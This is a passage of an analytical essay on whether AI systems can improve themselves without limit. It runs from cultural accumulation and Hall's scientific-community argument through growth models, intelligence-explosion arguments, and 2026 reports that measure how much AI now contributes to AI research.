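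A smaller difference could have the same effect. *Light Will be Thrown* (2016) argues that humans are probably the only species whose culture accumulates. Birds, monkeys and chimpanzees learn from each other, and some are inventive, but they may lack an efficient way to pass on what they know. Suppose a group invents ten techniques in each generation and forgets a fixed share of those it has. The number it knows settles at

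10 / (share forgotten).

A group that forgets half its techniques ends up with 20, while one that forgets 1 per cent ends up with 1,000. The second group is no more inventive, but it has fifty times as many techniques. Better communication could therefore explain much of the gap without anyone having an unlimited mind, and in this example even the group that forgets less reaches a ceiling.

Accumulation can help in another way. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) says that calling human culture open-ended also implies that its solutions need not stay stuck at local optima, because new opportunities can lead to further improvements. Cheap glass lenses, for example, made microscopes possible, and microscopes let people see bacteria. If each invention makes others possible, the number of inventions per generation can grow, and the ceiling in the example disappears. This is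 a property of the whole culture, which Hall considers next.

### Science as the learner

Hall's most important argument has four steps:

1. Memory, learning speed and death limit every scientist, but they don't limit the scientific community in the same way.
2. There seems to be no upper bound on what the community can learn in the long run.
3. Anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can build one that emulates a scientific community.
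4. So unlimited learning is possible for machines, and requires only human-level intelligence.

He supports the second step with the history of science. A prevailing theory can limit what scientists consider, but they eventually replace it. They have also developed ideas far removed from anything their ancestors needed, such as the theory of universal computers.

Such a history can't rule out a limit. Two quantities could both start at 1 and at first double every decade, with one doubling forever and the other slowing as it approaches a ceiling of one million. After ten decades the first would be 1,024 and the second 1,023, a difference too small for a historian of science to detect. After twenty decades the first would have passed a million, while the second would be about 512,000. Hall refuses to conclude from many stalled programs that every program must stall, and he should be equally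 cautious about concluding that science will never stall because it hasn't stalled so far.

The record of past discoveries refutes any claim that learning must stop at a low level. It is also better evidence than the feeling of having no limit, because other people can check the discoveries. But it supports only the claim that any limit is well above what people know now.

The first step is plausible, but the community has had other advantages besides time to think. It has gained new members in every generation and grown enormously, and it has acquired new instruments and data. Galileo discovered four moons of Jupiter in 1610 because he had a telescope, and no amount of thought about earlier observations would have revealed them. It is hard to say how much each of these advantages contributed, because they grew together. Mathematics depends less on instruments, so it is the best evidence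 that thought alone can produce a great deal of knowledge, although it has also needed new people.

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) reaches a related conclusion by a formal argument. Every physical system is finite, so no individual system can be the unlimited source of novelty that the paper's theory of open-ended intelligence requires. Either real systems don't meet the requirement or the novelty comes from outside the individual. A community of fixed size is also finite, so it has the same problem unless it can grow or keep learning from the world.

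Newcomers matter partly because they think differently. Hall worries that a single mind with unlimited time might become set in its ways and stay at a local maximum of knowledge. A community can escape because some of its members have other biases, as when Alfred Wegener argued for continental drift against the opinion of most geologists. A machine community would need similar variety. If a problem requires an unusual approach that each scientist has a 10 per cent chance of favouring, the chance that at least one of fifty independent scientists favours it is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for fifty identical copies of one machine.

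Apart from this condition, the third step is sound. If a machine can do a scientist's work, many such machines can do the work of many scientists. Given enough memory, one machine that ran a thousand times as fast as a person could do the work of a thousand scientists in turn, though it would still have to wait for experiments. The argument therefore shows that machines could be unlimited learners if science is one, and if the machines have variety and access to the world comparable to those of scientists.

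Hall partly accepts these conditions. He concludes that human-level AIs must first reach the level of research scientists and form a community before their self-improvement can build on itself without limit. He also suggests that the average human mind may lie just below universality, because a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140 and about 1 per cent of people become scientists or engineers. The figures match only roughly, since about 0.4 per cent of people score above 140 on the usual scale. He adds that people such as Newton and Einstein are generally thought to have seen things that others never could. If this is right, even human minds have different limits, and there could be ideas that Einstein could never have had.

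### Universal explainers and closed minds

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone or anything can understand. He argues that a brain is a physical computer and that universal computers differ only in speed and memory, which people can extend with paper and machines. He thinks that saying part of nature will always be beyond human explanation is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

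The philosopher Colin McGinn disagrees. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that thing. Monkeys can't grasp what an electron is, and he thinks people likewise can't grasp how the brain produces consciousness. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they aren't. He points out that a rat can learn many mazes, but not one in which the correct turns depend on prime numbers.

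Deutsch's argument has the same gap as the argument that a universal computer must be a universal learner, because being able to run a program doesn't mean being able to find it. A person who worked through a program by hand and got a correct theory of consciousness might still not understand the theory. McGinn and Chomsky rely on an analogy with animals that can't write anything down, build instruments or learn from earlier generations. People have used these methods to get around limits such as the inability to picture four dimensions. An unsolved problem doesn't show which view is right, because it may be a permanent mystery or just hard.

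A mind that could never understand one subject could still improve without limit in others. It might never understand consciousness, for example, but prove harder and harder theorems forever, which would make it universal in Hall's sense. But Hall also concludes that if people are universal, they can in time understand anything that any other universal learner can. The same is true of universal computers, but nobody has proved it for learners. Two learners could both improve forever while each never understood something the other did.

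## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

A learner that can improve forever may do so very slowly or faster and faster, depending largely on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. People who expect an intelligence explosion think a cleverer machine will be better at building machines. Doubters answer that the easy improvements come first. Both effects can operate at once, so the pace depends on which is stronger.

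### Growth with and without a ceiling

A machine that gains 10 points in its first year, 5 in its second, 2.5 in its third and so on improves forever, but never by more than 20 points in all. A simple equation covers many other cases. Let *I* be a machine's ability, which starts at 1 and grows at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *I*ᵖ.

The exponent *p* combines the two effects. If *p* is positive, a more able machine improves faster. If *p* is negative, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the machine's ability to find them.

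| *p* | Ability at time *t* | At *t* = 0.9 | At *t* = 10 | At *t* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | √(1 + 2*t*) | 1.7 | 4.6 | 14 |
| 0.5 | (1 + *t*/2)² | 2.1 | 36 | 2,601 |
| 1 | e*ᵗ* | 2.5 | 22,026 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |
| 2 | 1/(1 − *t*) | 10 | infinite since *t* = 1 | – |

With *p* = 0.5, the first doubling takes 0.83 units of time, and each later doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before. With *p* = 1, every doubling takes 0.69 units. With *p* = 2, the first doubling takes 0.5 units and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time. This is the mathematical form of an explosion, but no real machine becomes infinitely able, so the equation must stop holding before that unit of time is over.

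None of the four cases has a ceiling, not even *p* = −1, where every improvement makes the next one harder. So diminishing returns alone don't prove a limit. When the rate of improvement depends only on ability and changes smoothly with it, growth has a ceiling only if the rate falls to zero at some level. The machine that gains 10, 5 and 2.5 points has such a level, because its rate is proportional to the points it still lacks. Someone who argues that self-improvement must stop has to explain why the rate would fall to zero, not just that the easy improvements run out.

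### The case for an explosion

Good raised the possibility in 1951, in a review of a book by Hartree. Stafforini's *recursive self-improvement* quotes Good's remark that a machine would probably reach the threshold between being man's intellectual inferior and his superior if it "could do its own programming".

In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow. His definition makes it plausible that the machine could improve on human designs, but it doesn't establish how large the next improvement would be, or the one after that.

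Minsky made a similar prediction in *Scientific American* in 1966. He expected rapid evolution to begin once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement, but found it hard to say how close that was. Forty years later, he explained why baby machines had stopped improving.

In *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff modeled the idea mathematically. He assumed that machines would join the community of computer scientists and so speed up the improvement of computers. In his model, ability becomes infinite at a definite date, which he called the infinity point. For example, if researchers double the power of their machines in four years, and machines twice as powerful do the same work in half the time, infinitely many doublings take 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 years.

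The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in premises in *The Singularity* (2010):

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as a human.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers adds that each step will come fairly soon unless something prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines. He supports the third premise partly with a proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can build one 10 per cent better than itself, ability grows about 117-fold in fifty generations. But if the gain halves each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to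 2.5 per cent and so on, ability never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

Chalmers lists diminishing returns among the possible obstacles. He also argues only for AI++, a definite level, rather than unlimited improvement, so his argument would still be sound if machines reached that level and then stopped improving.

### The case for a slower climb

Hall accepts that improvement could be unlimited but expects it to start slowly. He thinks it requires a community of machine scientists, and in 2007 he estimated that only the ten or so most powerful supercomputers could run a human-level AI. He also pointed out that a new theory takes years to become working software. He predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI. But language models became good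 at programming early, which removes one of his reasons for expecting a slow start.

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the matter on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They disagreed mainly about where growth would happen. Yudkowsky thought one AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected many firms to contribute small improvements and trade them, so that no single project would get so far ahead. He still thought the economy as a whole could grow quickly. He estimated that it once doubled every 250,000 years, then every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, and that after another such change it might double in weeks or months.

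Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if chip engineers ran on the chips they designed. Human engineers had doubled the number of components on a chip about every two years. Engineers who became twice as fast with every doubling should need less and less time for each one.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. There were about 21 doublings in that period, so each needed on average roughly 15 per cent more research effort than the one before.

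This is clear evidence of diminishing returns, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky. Suppose chips did all the research, so that each doubling of their power also doubled the research effort. Each doubling would then need 15 per cent more effort than the one before but have twice as much available, so it would take 57.5 per cent as long. If the first doubling took two years, an endless series of doublings would take 4.7 years in total.

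The result changes if effort has to rise faster. Bloom's group found that the United States had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at a steady rate. At 2 per cent growth a year, output doubles in 35 years, so each doubling needs about 6.5 times as much effort as the last. If effort only doubled along with output, the next doubling would take more than three times as long. Output would still grow without limit, but growth would slow down instead of exploding.

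François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that science already improves its own tools. He judged that its progress has been roughly linear, even though the effort behind it has grown exponentially. Like Benthall's argument about speed, this counts only against an explosion. It also depends on how one measures progress, since there is no agreed unit for scientific discovery.

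The software engineer Ramez Naam made the same kind of argument about companies in 2010. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes Naam's example of Intel, which used its latest chips to design faster ones and still grew more slowly as it got larger. But Intel's chips never replaced its engineers, so its history doesn't show what would happen if they had. Vinding addresses that case by arguing that even with a million times as many software engineers, other bottlenecks such as hardware and energy would soon appear.

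### What AI contributes to AI research

By 2026 AI companies were using models to do much of the work of building new ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published internal figures in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value.

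Claude is best at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment about what to do next. It took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked models to suggest a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's step 64 per cent of the time. For 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude can therefore often help a researcher who is on the wrong track, but this isn't evidence that it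 generally chooses better than researchers do.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the safety problem of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Over 800 hours of combined running time, they closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible result. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules for the agents. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

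Claude has also become better at tasks without a clear specification. In Anthropic's coding sessions, its success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude judged whether each session succeeded, and changes in the mix of work can also temporarily shift the rate.

OpenAI says that it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows that the median OpenAI researcher's AI use cost almost nothing per day in February and about $600 per day by late August. The chart doesn't measure how much research this use produced. According to Naam's reading of OpenAI's data, summarized in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, AI can still automate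 only short chunks of the research process.

Attempts to have AI do whole research projects by itself have been less encouraging. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Trehan and Chopra examined four such attempts and found weaknesses both in research taste and in carrying out the work. Four attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that carrying out the research is a difficulty as well as choosing what to do.

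Easy improvements may also account for much of what agents have found. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples, because agents have so far mostly taken the low-hanging fruit. If so, an agent's early success is weak evidence of how it will do once the easy improvements run out, unless each new agent can also find harder ones.

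A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible gives an idea of how much work further progress takes. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, and that people needed roughly 16 hours for each 1 per cent gain in speed. At that rate, the full speedup took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. Most of the time went into ideas that failed. AI agents that started from a well-optimized version made only small contributions.

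### How much faster the work goes

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is easier than measuring it. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In a broader survey of technical workers by METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the median reported speed-up was three times, but the reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times.

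Such answers are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its framing and its coarse questions. People may also work much faster without speeding up the company to the same extent, because some parts of the work don't get faster. By a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law, if a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times as fast, the whole becomes

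1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

times as fast. If coding makes up half the work and becomes eight times as fast, the whole gets 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace. Anthropic found that people couldn't review code as quickly as Claude wrote it, so review became a new bottleneck.

METR then tried to measure how fast the whole company was progressing. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026 it examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. In its report of 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express quotes the passage). It measured improvement on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the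 computing power used for training.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On that guess, AI alone would have multiplied the pace by about 1.7. In informal polls in October, staff claimed to be up to twelve times as productive with the best internal model. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, but a twelvefold gain for staff needn't conflict with a much smaller gain for the company. By Amdahl's law, if just over half the work became twelve times as fast, the company would move 1.9 times as fast.

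There are good reasons for caution about METR's result. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but feared that the details would help others go faster too.

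Anthropic's published estimates had been lower. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they were at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, and about 1.7 times for a later model. All three figures come from one company and partly from the same data, so they aren't independent measurements.

Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason at length before answering. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. In that test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on.

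### Whether the loop sustains itself

A company that works twice as fast because of AI may just continue at twice the old pace. For an explosion, the faster work has to produce models that speed up the work again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* measures this with a reproduction number. If the number is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one generation of models to the next, as with Turing's supercritical minds. Progress can be fast even when the number is below 1, and it may not visibly accelerate at first when the number is higher.

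Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop would have to be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress speeds up while the numbers of staff and chips stay fixed. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have each roughly tripled every year, so they assume that doubling the effort eventually doubles the efficiency.
2. Past models suggest that doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.
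3. To sustain the loop, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort again, which works out at about 15 per cent per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. If AI had made researchers four times as productive by the time of the later model, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues judge that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, which would require 15 per cent per point.

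The fourfold figure came from Anthropic's staff, who think it is probably too high. If the true gain was 1.5 times, each point was worth only 2.6 per cent and the loop would need to be about six times as strong. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* similarly estimated in September 2026 that it would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong.

But the return per point is probably rising. The return on the latest points may be much higher than the average over all 16, and the latest return determines whether the loop sustains itself now. In the October polls, staff reported about twice the productivity gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the new model was less than five points better and the answers were accurate, the return was above 15 per cent per point. Polls this weak can't establish that, but they show how quickly a calculation based on earlier models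 could go out of date.

Economists also disagree about how fast the difficulty is rising. Noahpinion reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found each unit of AI progress becoming more expensive and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argues instead that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems within a few years.

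Patel's comparison works best for the parts of AI research where results can be checked reliably, such as making a program run faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that an acceleration might stay narrow, with models rapidly improving at mathematics, coding and optimizing algorithms but not at work whose quality is hard to judge. The acceleration might also be temporary, because software that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, however good the programmer is.

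In a July note on the work, METR (2026) says its researchers don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The November report likewise found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but METR said it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times and had little confidence in that conclusion.

Forecasters took the November report seriously. *Quickly, There's No Time*, on the blog thezvi, reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, now expects very rapid progress very soon. The companies have also become more open about recursive self-improvement (RSI). The post *2027*, on the personal blog therandomarchivist, reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that his company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". These statements show what informed people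 expect, but they aren't measurements of the loop.

### People, chips and data

METR found that Anthropic's researchers still control the process and mostly use AI as an assistant. McCandlish summarized its view this way: AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. People choose the problems, decide which results to trust and recognize when an approach has failed. Anthropic estimates that these decisions make up less than a tenth of the work. If people spent most of their time on them and left the rest of the work to Claude, each person could direct far more work, so Anthropic thinks progress could keep speeding up even if Claude never learned to make such decisions well.

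Chips matter for research as well as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 10 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went into final training runs and the rest into experiments and other training. A model that can generate ten times as many ideas for experiments doesn't help much if there are only enough chips to run as many as before. The supply of chips has grown quickly so far. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

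Better algorithms may also need more chips before they are of any use. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals

min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power available for training. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* from 100 to 1,000 then adds nothing. Here self-improvement has a ceiling, but a company can raise it by buying chips. Data could impose a similar limit, because some researchers think that most progress in algorithms has really come from better data. Models may be able to produce some of that data themselves, at least where they have a good way to check it.

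This loop differs in an important way from the idea that people called a fallacy, which was a machine that learns and improves itself. A model at Anthropic or OpenAI mostly writes code and runs experiments that help people train its successor, so it has taken over part of the job that Turing gave to the experimenter who compares child machines. The system that improves is the whole company, with its staff, models, chips and data. The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to the original idea because it rewrote its own tools, but its language model stayed fixed.

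The old programs also had less outside help when they stalled. AM ran on one computer and received very little from outside once it had started. Leading AI companies have been doubling or tripling their staff every year, and their supply of chips has grown even faster, so we can't tell from their progress what their models would achieve without this help. A fair comparison with AM would freeze the staff, the chips and the human-made data, and let the models train one successor after another. Nobody seems to have published such a test with leading models.

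The economists' equations can't replace the test. When the return on each point of capability falls short of the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues describe the result as "fizzling out". But if that return stays constant, their equation behaves like the one with *p* below 1, so progress slows but never stops. The equation can show whether the loop is strong enough for an explosion, but not whether there is a ceiling, because the assumption of constant returns already rules one out.
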